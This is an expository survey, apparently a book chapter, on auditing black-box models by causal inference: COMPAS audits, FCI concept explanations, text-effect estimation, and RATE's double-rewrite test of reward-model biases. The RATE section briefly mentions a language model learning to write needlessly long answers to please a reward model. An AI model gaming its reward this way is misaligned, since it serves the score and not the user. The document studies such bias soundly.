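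A separate test checks whether R depends on Z when X is ignored. If neither test finds a dependence, the ranking passes. If only this test finds one, Ferrara concludes that Z affects the ranking through X; if both do, Ferrara concludes that Z affects it directly.

This last conclusion requires that X include everything relevant that the ranking system used. With the COMPAS records, a difference that came from the missing job answers would look like a direct effect of race. Hidden inputs can also make the test's result wrong when they are unrelated to race. Suppose that being Black and using drugs both lead to more arrests, and that drug use also raises the score through the questionnaire. Among people with the same number of arrests, white defendants will then tend to use more drugs, for the same reason that age and diet became correlated among people with the same smoking habits. Condor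 could then report a direct effect of race where there is none.

Ferrara first tested Condor on artificial rankings of 1,000 people, where it reliably detected direct influence and reported none when there was none. Ferrara then used real attributes from the COMPAS data (6,172 people) and the Adult census data (48,842 people), with rankings that combined a merit score and a score based on protected attributes in known proportions. When random noise replaced the protected attribute, Condor correctly reported no influence, while two of the three older methods reported influence that did not exist. But on the COMPAS data, every method reported no influence when the protected attributes had less than half of the weight in the ranking. Ferrara counts these results as correct, although the protected attributes did have a direct influence. A finding of no influence therefore does not prove that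 a ranking ignores race.

In the final test, Ferrara applied Condor to five real data sets, taking the rankings from each data set's target column instead of constructing them. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in the Adult data. Adult's target column records whether a person has a high income, so this result is about who earns more in the United States. Condor has not yet been tested on a ranking from a deployed system whose inputs are partly hidden.

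### Whose cases does the average cover?

An average effect also depends on which people are in the records. Rudin, Wang and Coker estimate that aging from 22 to 27 lowers the general COMPAS score by 0.28 points, and aging from 52 to 57 lowers it by 0.11. Records from a jail with many young defendants would therefore show a larger average effect of age than records from a jail with older defendants, even though both jails use the same formula.

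An auditor who can query a model but doesn't know whom it serves has the same difficulty. *P2NIA* proves that if the auditor's cases come from a distribution at a distance α from the real one, the error in a fairness measure can be as large as α. (The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

The same paper gives the example of a model that predicts whether people in California earn over $50,000. Among Californians, the shares of men and women it predicts to be high earners differ by 0.01. An auditor who used people from another state instead would misestimate this gap by 0.13 on average. A common legal rule of thumb allows a gap of up to about 0.2. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model broke this rule. Records of real cases have an advantage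 over queries because they avoid this error, as long as the company hasn't chosen which records to release.

### What access do auditors have now?

Northpointe says that every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to the score's variables, logic and scoring process, but defendants do not have this access. Rudin and colleagues cite the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. The court required each report to include a written warning that the company treats the weights as proprietary.

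A jail in New Mexico still uses COMPAS, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. Jackson and Mendoza, who also wrote Northpointe's reply to Rudin, Wang and Coker, did the jail's previous validation in 2020. Such a validation checks how well scores predict behavior, but doesn't estimate how any input affects the score.

Outside auditors of other systems are often in a similar position. Ferrara (2026) assumes they typically see the inputs and the final ranking but not the scoring logic or the training data. Zaccour and colleagues (2025) found much the same for public-sector algorithms. According to *P2NIA*, companies usually keep the distribution of their cases confidential, citing privacy and trade secrets.

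European law gives affected people some rights to an explanation, but Binkyte and colleagues question how much these will help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It doesn't clearly require technical information, and the person has to show that the decision affected them significantly, which may be hard before seeing the explanation. The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have let victims ask a court for evidence about a system, but later withdrew it.

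Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should always be able to query the system, because they can then attribute what they find to the system and not to gaps in the data. For COMPAS, more complete records would help even without query access. If agencies have full access, as Northpointe says, a county could release the missing questionnaire answers for past defendants, with names removed, and researchers could repeat the race analysis with all the inputs.

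## What if the explanation uses concepts that are not the model's inputs?

Unlike the COMPAS researchers, who lacked most of the model's inputs, an analyst studying an image classifier can have every input and still be unable to use them to explain its labels, because the inputs are pixels. Changing one pixel hardly ever changes the label. Changing the background or lighting may change it, but doing so alters thousands of pixels at once.

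Numair Sani, Daniel Malinsky and Ilya Shpitser, in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, therefore propose explaining predictions in terms of concepts. A concept is a property a person would name, such as a curved beak or fluid around a lung. They posted the paper in 2020 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

LIME and SHAP both produced pixel-level explanations of a network that classifies birds, and both highlighted parts of the bird. But wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so we can't tell from a highlighted wing which of them the network uses.

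### Why hidden confounding comes back

Unconfoundedness holds by definition when the table contains all the inputs of a fixed model. It is not guaranteed when the table contains concepts instead, because no list of concepts covers everything in an image. The model predicts from the pixels, and concepts missing from the list affect those pixels too.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A good bicycle detector may ignore cars, so erasing them would not change its output, but its output will still correlate with the presence of cars.

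They measured this bias on artificial images of a single red or green bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 60% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 40% of the vertical bars. Recoloring the bars did not change the classifier's output, so the true effect of color was 0.00, but the naive estimate was 0.21. A perfect classifier would give a naive estimate of 0.20 if horizontal and vertical bars were equally common, because 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars would then be horizontal.

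An analyst who has recorded each bar's orientation can adjust for it and get the right answer. For natural images, Goyal and colleagues think analysts can rarely account for all the confounders.

### A model that needs two bars

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser accept that the list will be incomplete and look for conclusions that hold anyway. They tested their approach on artificial images that contain any combination of a vertical bar (V), a horizontal bar (H), a circle (C) and a triangle (T). A neural network detects the shapes, and a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images uses these detections to predict a yes-or-no label. The combined model is right 77.89% of the time.

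With the coefficients that they report, the model predicts "yes" when this sum is above zero:

−1.83 + 1.28V + 1.56H + 0.09C + 0.07T

The sum is at least 1.01 when both bars are present and at most −0.10 when only one is. The model therefore outputs yes exactly when both bars are present, and circles and triangles never change its output.

The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the concept list, as an analyst might do by mistake. In these images, a horizontal bar makes a triangle more likely. We can calculate from the simulation's equations that the model outputs yes for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of images without one. Adjusting for vertical bars and circles reduces this 40-point difference to about 14 points, but the true effect of triangles is zero, and no adjustment for the listed concepts can remove the remaining difference.

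### How FCI works

Sani and colleagues handle missing concepts with an existing algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It takes a table with one row per image, containing the listed concepts and the model's prediction, and returns a causal graph. FCI doesn't query the model, so it works when only records are available.

It relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among images with the same value of the third, knowing one of the two does not help to predict the other. In outline, the algorithm has four steps:

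1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent, or if they are independent given some set of other variables.
3. Look for variables A, B and D where A and D are both joined to B but not to each other. If the set that made A and D independent did not include B, then B is a collider. Draw arrowheads pointing into B on both edges, which mean that B causes neither A nor D.
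4. Use further rules to orient other edges where only one direction is consistent with the results so far.

Sani and colleagues add the constraint that the prediction causes none of the concepts. This is safe for an image classifier because its output cannot change what is in the picture, though the constraint would fail if the people who annotated the images had seen the predictions. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) imposes a similar constraint when the outcome is a real event, such as surviving the Titanic or having diabetes. The constraint can be wrong in such cases. For example, diabetes raises blood glucose, a column in their diabetes data.

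### How the method clears the triangle

In the shapes example, the table contains V, C, T and the prediction, Ŷ. Circles are unrelated to vertical bars and to the prediction, so FCI removes those two edges. The circle and the prediction are both still joined to the triangle, but they are independent when the triangle is not held fixed, so the triangle is a collider and does not cause the prediction. The added constraint rules out the prediction causing the triangle. The triangle and the prediction must therefore be correlated through a hidden common cause. This is correct, because the common cause is the horizontal bar, which is missing from the list.

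The same argument works without a graph. About 53% of images with a circle contain a triangle, compared with 30% of images without one. If triangles made the model output yes more often, it would also output yes more often for images with a circle. But it outputs yes for 36% of the images in each group.

The circle therefore acts much like an instrument. If the table had contained only V, T and Ŷ, every pair would have been correlated and FCI could not have ruled out the triangle as a cause. An analyst who leaves out a true cause may still get a correct answer, but only if the list happens to include something like the circle.

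The graph can contain three types of edge between a concept Z and the prediction.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The concept causes the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | The concept does not cause the prediction, but they share a hidden common cause |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | The concept causes the prediction, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| no edge | They are independent given some set of the listed concepts |

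In the simulation, the triangle got the second type and the vertical bar got the third. The vertical bar is a cause, but the records can't rule out that a hidden common cause explains all of its correlation with the prediction.

A directed edge from one concept to another can represent an effect that runs through concepts not on the list, whereas the entries in Khademi and Honavar's causal attribution represent direct effects.

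### Birds

The first test on real images used photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image. Sani and colleagues sorted the species into nine groups, such as gulls and wrens, and kept 3,538 images. They trained a network that chose the right group for 86.57% of the test images. They also merged the attributes into 26 broader ones, such as wing shape, which can be rounded, pointed, broad, tapered or long.

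They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the data, and counted how often each attribute's edge to the prediction was → or ∘→. In the published version, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape are the most stable possible causes. Wing color does not appear to matter, a distinction that neither LIME nor SHAP could make.

Sani and colleagues could not know which attributes the network really used, so they judged the result by its plausibility. They describe the three attributes as "intuitively salient" for telling birds apart. But in a 2023 preprint of the same paper, they apply that description to size, eye color and bill shape, which they name as the most stable causes. They used a much stricter significance threshold in the preprint, 0.00001 instead of 0.05. One of the preprint's figure captions still mentions the wings, so part of the difference may be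 an editing error. Both lists sound reasonable, so plausibility is weak evidence that a list is right.

The missing edges are also weak evidence. FCI removes an edge as soon as one test fails to find a dependence, and it can run up to 15,276 tests for each attribute, because each test can condition on any set of up to four of the 25 other attributes. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, which leaves fewer than six images per combination on average. A real cause can easily lose its edge because there are too few images to detect the dependence.

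Errors in the annotations have the opposite effect. Suppose the network uses wing shape, and wing color correlates with it. If annotators often record the wrong shape, holding the recorded shape fixed does not hold the real shape fixed, so wing color will still correlate with the prediction and may keep an edge it should have lost.

### Chest X-rays

The second test used a network that detects pneumonia. Sani and colleagues took 120 X-rays that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and 120 whose reports listed no findings. (The preprint leaves out one image with missing information, for a total of 239.) The network classified 41 of the 55 test images correctly (74.55%). The concepts were seven findings that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

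Across 100 bootstrap samples, three findings were stable possible causes of the prediction: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (denser areas in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant in patients with pneumonia. The analysis did not identify masses or nodules as important.

This result is hard to interpret because the 120 comparison images without pneumonia had no findings at all. All seven concepts are absent from them, so any image with an effusion is a pneumonia image. A network that recognized pneumonia by some other sign and did not use effusions would still predict pneumonia more often for images with an effusion. The tests have the most power for findings that are common among the pneumonia patients, which may be why these three stood out.

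FCI is supposed to guard against such hidden causes, but the stability count weakens this protection by adding → and ∘→ together. The constraint on the prediction already supplies the arrowhead in ∘→. A finding that merely correlates with the prediction will therefore get this edge whenever FCI can't determine whether it is a cause, as the triangle would have without the circle. It could then be counted as a possible cause in every bootstrap sample and so appear stable. Reporting the two edge types separately would have shown how often FCI had positive evidence of causation.

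### Effects that cancel and concepts that coincide

FCI also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when exactly one of two marks is present, and each mark appears independently in half of the images. The classifier outputs yes for half of the images with the first mark and half of those without it, and the same is true of the second. FCI would remove the edges between the marks and the output, implying that neither mark matters, although together they determine every output.

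Exact cancellation is rare in theory, but Salgado and colleagues note that approximate cancellation can occur in samples of modest size. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes faithfulness as "often violated in real-world datasets". Neural networks can combine concepts in complicated ways, so an analyst has no particular reason to expect faithfulness to hold for one.

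Concepts that determine each other cause a related failure, and Sani and colleagues assume the list contains none. Suppose a bird has a hooked bill if and only if it has a striped tail, and the classifier uses only the bill. Among images with the same tail, the bill never varies, so it can't be related to the prediction. FCI can then remove the edge between the bill and the prediction, and by the same reasoning the tail's edge as well. This failure is harder to notice than the one in the Parkinson's data, where two versions of one measurement produced absurd estimates, because the true cause would just be missing from the graph.

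Merging the 312 bird attributes into 26 removed some ties of this kind, since a bird with a solid back pattern cannot also have a striped one. Sani and colleagues also looked for methods that extract concepts automatically, but concluded that none was suitable because the extracted features often mean nothing to a person.

### Which concepts matter, but not by how much

The graph contains no effect sizes, so a concept that changes one prediction in a hundred can get the same edge as one that determines nearly all of them.

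The vertical bar shows why effect sizes are hard to estimate. The model outputs yes for 80% of images with a vertical bar and for none without one, so the naive estimate of the bar's effect is 80 percentage points. But the process that generates the images adds a horizontal bar more often when there is a vertical one.

| Change | Effect on the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Make the process always draw a vertical bar, instead of never, and let horizontal bars respond | 72 points |
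| Add a vertical bar to every finished image, instead of erasing it, and leave horizontal bars alone | 42 points |

These are a total effect and a direct effect. The edge V ∘→ Ŷ is compatible with both, and with no effect.

According to *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026), other algorithms can sometimes derive a formula for an effect from such a graph, or bounds on the effect when the graph doesn't determine it. The bounds may be wide. For the total effect of the vertical bar, replacing each missing outcome with its lowest and highest possible values gives a range from −9 to 91 points.

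### Can anyone change a concept alone?

Both changes to the vertical bar are clearly defined, but many concepts do not specify how to change the inputs. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, its brightness is their average, and the model's output is x₁. We can raise brightness by 1 in at least three ways. Adding 2 to x₁ raises the output by 2, adding 2 to x₂ leaves it unchanged, and adding 1 to both raises it by 1. Brightness therefore has no single effect on this model's output.

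Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed this problem for many kinds of variables. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes that, for this reason, interventions on averages are not well defined. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) holds that grouping small variables into a large one makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the interventions we allow. For wing pattern, this would mean that the classifier responds the same way to thick and thin stripes, and an analyst can't know in advance whether it does.

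A model's own inputs trivially meet the requirement that every treated case receive the same version of the treatment, but many concepts do not. Goyal and colleagues address this by defining a concept's effect relative to a particular process for making images. One such process is pasting a fixed picture of a car into a photograph, and another is the natural way cars come to be on streets. Sani and colleagues also assume a process that turns concepts into pixels, so changing the wing shape means redrawing the bird with that process. Specifying the process makes the question well defined, but the answer may differ for another process. Goyal and colleagues also assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude each other.

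Sani and colleagues describe a case in which Google's image-labeling service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When users crudely recolored the skin to light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin color affected the label, but the edit may also have changed edges or contrast, and the service may have responded to those.

### Editing images with query access

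An analyst who can query the model can make such edits systematically and measure their effects. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, then compared the classifier's outputs for each pair. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the classifier relied partly on color, with a true effect of 0.58. The better version of their method estimated this effect at 0.59 and the other version at 0.30, while the naive estimate was 1.00. They warn that a generative model can learn the confounding in the data, for example by adding cars whenever it draws a bicycle.

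*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from real photographs. A multimodal language model lists the concepts in an image, a second model finds each concept's pixels, and a third replaces them with plausible background. A concept's effect is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. For one standard network, removing the most influential concept in each image lowered confidence by 94% on average.

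That figure partly reflects how much of the picture disappears. In the macaw example, "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" are among the concepts with large effects, while "beak" and "eye" have very small ones. Removing the parrot presumably removes the whole bird, which would make any working classifier less confident. The method also can't separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both belong to the same pixels. Sani and colleagues found the same limitation in LIME and SHAP.

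*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal model of the concepts with a mapping from concepts to images. The analyst can then estimate how likely a change in one concept would be to change a prediction, including through its effects on other concepts. However, the analyst has to supply the causal graph and assume that the concepts have no hidden common causes. FCI needs neither, which is its main advantage for an analyst who has only annotated images and a list of predictions.

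## Do estimates from records hold up for language models?

Explaining a language model's output raises the same difficulty as explaining an image classifier's. Changing one word of the input rarely matters much, and people usually ask about a property of the whole text, such as whether polite requests get better answers. But texts are easier to edit than photographs, so researchers have built tests with a reference answer.

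### When the text gives the treatment away

Suppose we want to know whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply from a company. Polite and rude customers may complain about different things, so we have to adjust for the subject and for anything else in the text that affects the reply. Nobody has a list of those things, and adjusting for the entire text doesn't work, because the text also determines whether the complaint is polite. Given the entire text, the probability of politeness is either 0 or 1, so positivity fails for every record.

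Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, found a way to avoid this problem. They divide a text into a part that reflects only its politeness, a part that reflects only its other properties, and a part that reflects both. Only the last two can confound the comparison. If we could drop the first part, we could no longer tell for certain from the rest whether a complaint was polite, and we could compare polite complaints with rude ones.

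We can't mark which words belong to which part, so Gui and Veitch let the outcome decide. They train a language model to make two predictions for each text x: Q₁(x), the outcome if readers perceive it as polite, and Q₀(x), the outcome if they perceive it as rude. These two numbers replace the text in the adjustment. A second model then estimates g(x), the probability that a text with these two predictions is polite. With A = 1 for polite texts, and p for the share of texts that are polite, the estimate is

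(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Q₀(xᵢ)) × [ Aᵢ/p − (1 − Aᵢ) g(xᵢ) / (p(1 − g(xᵢ))) ]

The first term in the brackets compares the outcomes of polite texts with the outcomes predicted if those same texts had been rude. The second term corrects those predictions using the prediction errors on texts that actually were rude. This is a version of the augmented inverse-probability score, averaged over the polite texts only.

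To test it, they took 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products and compared five-star ratings, as the treatment, with ratings of one or two stars. They simulated the outcome so that the true effect was 1 or 0, with whether the product was a CD as a confounder. Across eight settings, their estimator's average error was between 0.002 and 0.114. Using the outcome predictions alone gave errors between 0.076 and 0.563, and was more accurate in only one setting. The estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of the runs, compared with 0% to 2% for outcome predictions alone.

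Gui and Veitch then studied real complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. The naive estimate was that politeness lowered the chance of a reply within 15 days by 3.8 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate was that it raised the chance by 20 points. The true effect is unknown for these data, but the change of sign shows how much adjustment can matter.

The outcome there was a company's reply. Using the method on a language model's output requires the stronger assumption that the purely polite words affect the output only by making the text polite. A clerk may not care whether a customer writes "please" or "kindly", but a language model processes the words themselves and may respond differently to each.

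### Changing the representation instead of the text

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to explain a text model by estimating causal effects from observational data. Its example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. The classifier's output may correlate with mentions of a particular politician, but articles about that politician also use different adjectives, and the classifier may be responding to those.

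At the time, language models could not reliably rewrite an article to change one concept and leave the rest alone. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the classifier's internal representation of the text. They trained a second copy of the underlying language model to "forget" the politician while retaining other concepts chosen as controls. The estimated effect is the difference between the outputs based on the two copies.

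This method needs no edited texts, but it requires retraining the language model inside the classifier, so an outsider who has only a table of inputs and outputs cannot use it.

### Restaurant reviews with edited copies

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark for comparing such methods. They paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each edit changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else the same. For example, an edit might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from one to five stars.

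The reference effect for a review is the classifier's output for the edited copy minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without using the edited copy.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | Compares average outputs for reviews with different values of the concept | Outputs only |
| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression of the outputs on the concepts | Outputs only |
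| Matching | Finds another review with the wanted concept values and compares the two outputs | Outputs only |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP | Find directions in the internal representation that correspond to concepts | Weights |
| CausaLM | Retrains the representation to forget a concept | Training procedure |

Matching, which Abraham and colleagues included as a simple baseline, did best overall. INLP and the S-Learner were the only other methods to equal the best result on any measure. An analyst with only recorded reviews and outputs could therefore have done as well as researchers with the classifier's weights. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of having the weights, because matching and the S-Learner also used predicted labels for all four aspects of each review, which most of the other methods did not.

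The edited copies also show how the effects on a classifier differ from those on human readers. Changing the described service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model fine-tuned for this task, by 1.42. For food, the two effects were nearly equal, at 1.84 and 1.90.

### How good is a match?

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, compared several matching methods on the same restaurant reviews. They also had a language model write the edited copy and ran the classifier on it. The table gives the average error over five classifiers, where 0 is perfect. The second column averages over ten matches or ten rewrites.

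| Comparison text | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded review with a similar propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random recorded review with the wanted value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Recorded review that also agrees on the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Recorded review chosen by a learned measure of similarity | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| New review written by ChatGPT after three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |

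Choosing a review that matches on the other concepts lowers the error by only about a tenth compared with choosing one at random. Propensity matching is worse than random choice, probably because of the problem Gui and Veitch describe. If the text reveals the treatment, the propensity score is close to 0 or 1 and provides little other information for matching.

The best matching method uses a language model that Gat and colleagues trained to place a review close to its edited versions and far from reviews that differ in the wrong concepts. ChatGPT wrote the edited versions for this training, but the method never submits them to the classifier it explains. The method still needs a causal graph to specify which concepts a match should share.

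When the researchers added the human-edited copies to the reviews available for matching, this method's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The method could find a good match when one existed, so most of its error came from a shortage of comparable reviews. This is the overlap problem again, and a better measure of similarity would not remove it.

ChatGPT's rewrites had about half the error of the matches, but the analyst has to run the classifier on every new review. This evidence suggests that query access would be well worth having.

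### A newer benchmark reverses the ranking

Rewriting lost its advantage in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026). They wrote equations for how concepts affect each other, drew values from them, and had GPT-4o turn each set of values into a text. In one data set, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement with those details. The second data set contains interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, and the third contains forum posts about symptoms.

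To change a concept, they set it to a new value and recalculated every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then wrote the text again with the same fictional author and outline, and with no randomness in its word choice. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts. For each data set, the explanation methods had 500 texts without edited copies.

| Method | Average error | Orderings correct | Error when explaining GPT-4o |
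|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 69% | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 69% | 0.53 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 49% | 0.58 |

The middle column shows how often each method correctly ranked two changes by the size of their effect on the output. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the rewrites did no better.

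Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit short texts much as people do, and people had written the reference copies. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. The people who edited the reviews kept everything else the same, which gives a direct effect. In the newer benchmark, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, which gives a total effect. The prompt listed which concepts could change as a result but not how, so the rewriting model had to infer the changes. Recorded texts come from the process that determines how the concepts affect each other, so a good match already reflects those effects.

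The best matching method judges similarity with a language model fine-tuned to predict a label that three of the five explained models were also fine-tuned to predict. For one of these three, DeBERTa, the error was only 0.16, perhaps because both models had learned to use the same features of the text. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the error was 0.48, only slightly better than matching on concepts. An analyst studying a commercial language model should expect an error closer to 0.48.

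Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to each concept. They report that models without fine-tuning, such as GPT-4o, are less sensitive to race, gender and age, and attribute this to the developers' efforts to reduce bias. Most of their measurements fit this pattern, but in the workplace-violence data, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than the other four models did.

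### What does a reward model reward?

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers for quality. If the reward model scores long answers higher, the language model may learn to write needlessly long ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how an attribute such as length affects the score.

The naive estimate includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the attribute. If negative film reviews contain more typos, a reward model that gives lower scores for typos will appear to give lower scores for negativity.

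A better method is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes. But language models also tidy up the text. GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change nothing but the attribute, so comparing an original with its rewrite partly measures the effect of tidying.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite every answer twice. The second rewrite restores the attribute, and they compare the two rewrites so that both texts are tidy. Let R be the score, y an answer, y₀ its rewrite without the attribute and y₁ its rewrite with it. A second subscript marks the second rewrite, so y₀₁ is y rewritten first without the attribute and then with it.

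| Estimator | For an answer with the attribute | For an answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(y₀) | R(y₁) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(y₀₁) − R(y₀) | R(y₁) − R(y₁₀) |

Averaging these differences over all answers gives the estimated average causal effect.

### Typos and vowels

In the first test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel.

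| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel and has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant and has no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

If these were the only reviews, the naive estimate would be −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. The single-rewrite estimate would be the average of −2.0 and 0, or −1.0, because the first rewrite removed the typos along with the vowel. The double-rewrite estimate would be the average of 0 and −0.1, or −0.05.

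The full test gave the same pattern. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should also be close to zero. Reber and colleagues selected 9,374 reviews so that length and sentiment were unrelated, then repeated the test with increasingly strong correlations between the two. In the most extreme version, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

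In that extreme version, no method could have separated length from sentiment using the records alone, because there were no short positive reviews or long negative ones. Rewriting solves this by creating such reviews. But RATE therefore requires query access, since the analyst must submit the new texts to the model and see their scores. The rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews rewritten twice.

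### Two assumptions behind the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o may correct typos, but it must be equally likely to do so when adding the attribute as when removing it.

Suppose instead that the rewriting model lengthens a review whenever it makes the sentiment more positive, and shortens it whenever it makes the sentiment more negative. A reward model that adds one point for length and none for sentiment will then appear to add one point for positive sentiment. A third or fourth rewrite would not help, because the same error would occur each time.

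The second assumption is that the score is a sum of two parts:

R = R₁(prompt, attribute, features that rewriting never changes) + R₂(prompt, features that rewriting may change)

This rules out, for example, a reward model that lowers scores for typos only in positive reviews. For such a model, the double rewrite would correctly measure the effect of sentiment in tidy reviews, but that effect would differ in the original reviews.

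The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can fully verify them for a real reward model. Some attributes also don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a sentiment and then reverse it, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

The effect of editing a prompt is also ambiguous, like the effect of an image's brightness, because replacing "male" with "female" in a patient's description changes other properties of the text too. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes testing whether the edit changes the output more than harmless rewording does.

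### Is length bias real?

Reber and colleagues conclude that the bias towards long answers that many developers attribute to reward models may be mostly an artifact of naive estimates. They compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several leading reward models and found that the naive ones were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

In one of their examples, the reward model ArmoRM scored a forum answer about video games, written without capital letters, at 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, which looks like a reward for length. But when GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain had come from better writing. Across the eight randomly chosen answers they list from this data set, the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate 0.002, though eight answers are too few to settle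 the question.

One of the models, from the Korean company NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, it reduced that preference less than the naive estimates suggest, and may have started to penalize complexity.

The first assumption is also doubtful for length. To lengthen an answer, a model has to add something, such as an example or a qualification, and to shorten one it has to choose what to cut. If it adds and removes padding, the estimate measures the effect of padding. A developer may want to know that effect, but long answers in the real records may be long because they contain more information.

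### Steering a text and removing the treatment

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) create variation differently. They find a feature inside a language model that corresponds to a concept, such as insults, and strengthen it by different amounts while the model writes. They do this to study how the concept affects an outcome, such as how civil readers find the text.

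Strengthening one feature of a text tends to change others, so estimating its effect requires adjusting for the rest of the text. Feldman and colleagues summarize the text with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers computed by another model. But the embedding predicts almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak, so adjusting for it leaves almost no overlap, meaning that few texts with similar embeddings differ in the feature's strength. Feldman and colleagues call this the naive approach, though it fails because it adjusts for too much, unlike a simple difference in means, which adjusts for nothing.

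Their solution, residualization, is to predict each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction, and adjust for what remains. They tested it on texts selected from a pool of 607,500 that they had generated with three language models. With simulated outcomes and a true average effect of 5, residualization substantially reduced the bias compared with adjusting for the full embedding.

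This test is more favourable to the method than real data would be, because the simulated outcomes depended on the residualized embeddings themselves. Suppose texts with more insults are 30 words longer on average, each word adds 0.1 to the outcome, and insults have no effect. The difference in means is then 3. For a yes-or-no treatment, residualizing length subtracts each group's average length, so both groups end up with the same average. Adjusting for the residualized length therefore leaves the estimate at 3, whereas adjusting for the original length would have given the correct answer of 0.

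Residualization restores overlap, but it can discard the confounding that the analyst wanted to adjust for. The researchers' theory allows for the resulting bias, which can be as large as 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features of the two groups still differ after adjustment and L measures how strongly the outcome depends on those features. In the example, δ is still the full 30 words.

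An outside analyst could apply residualization to recorded texts, but not the steering, which requires the language model's weights.

### Logs of deployed language models

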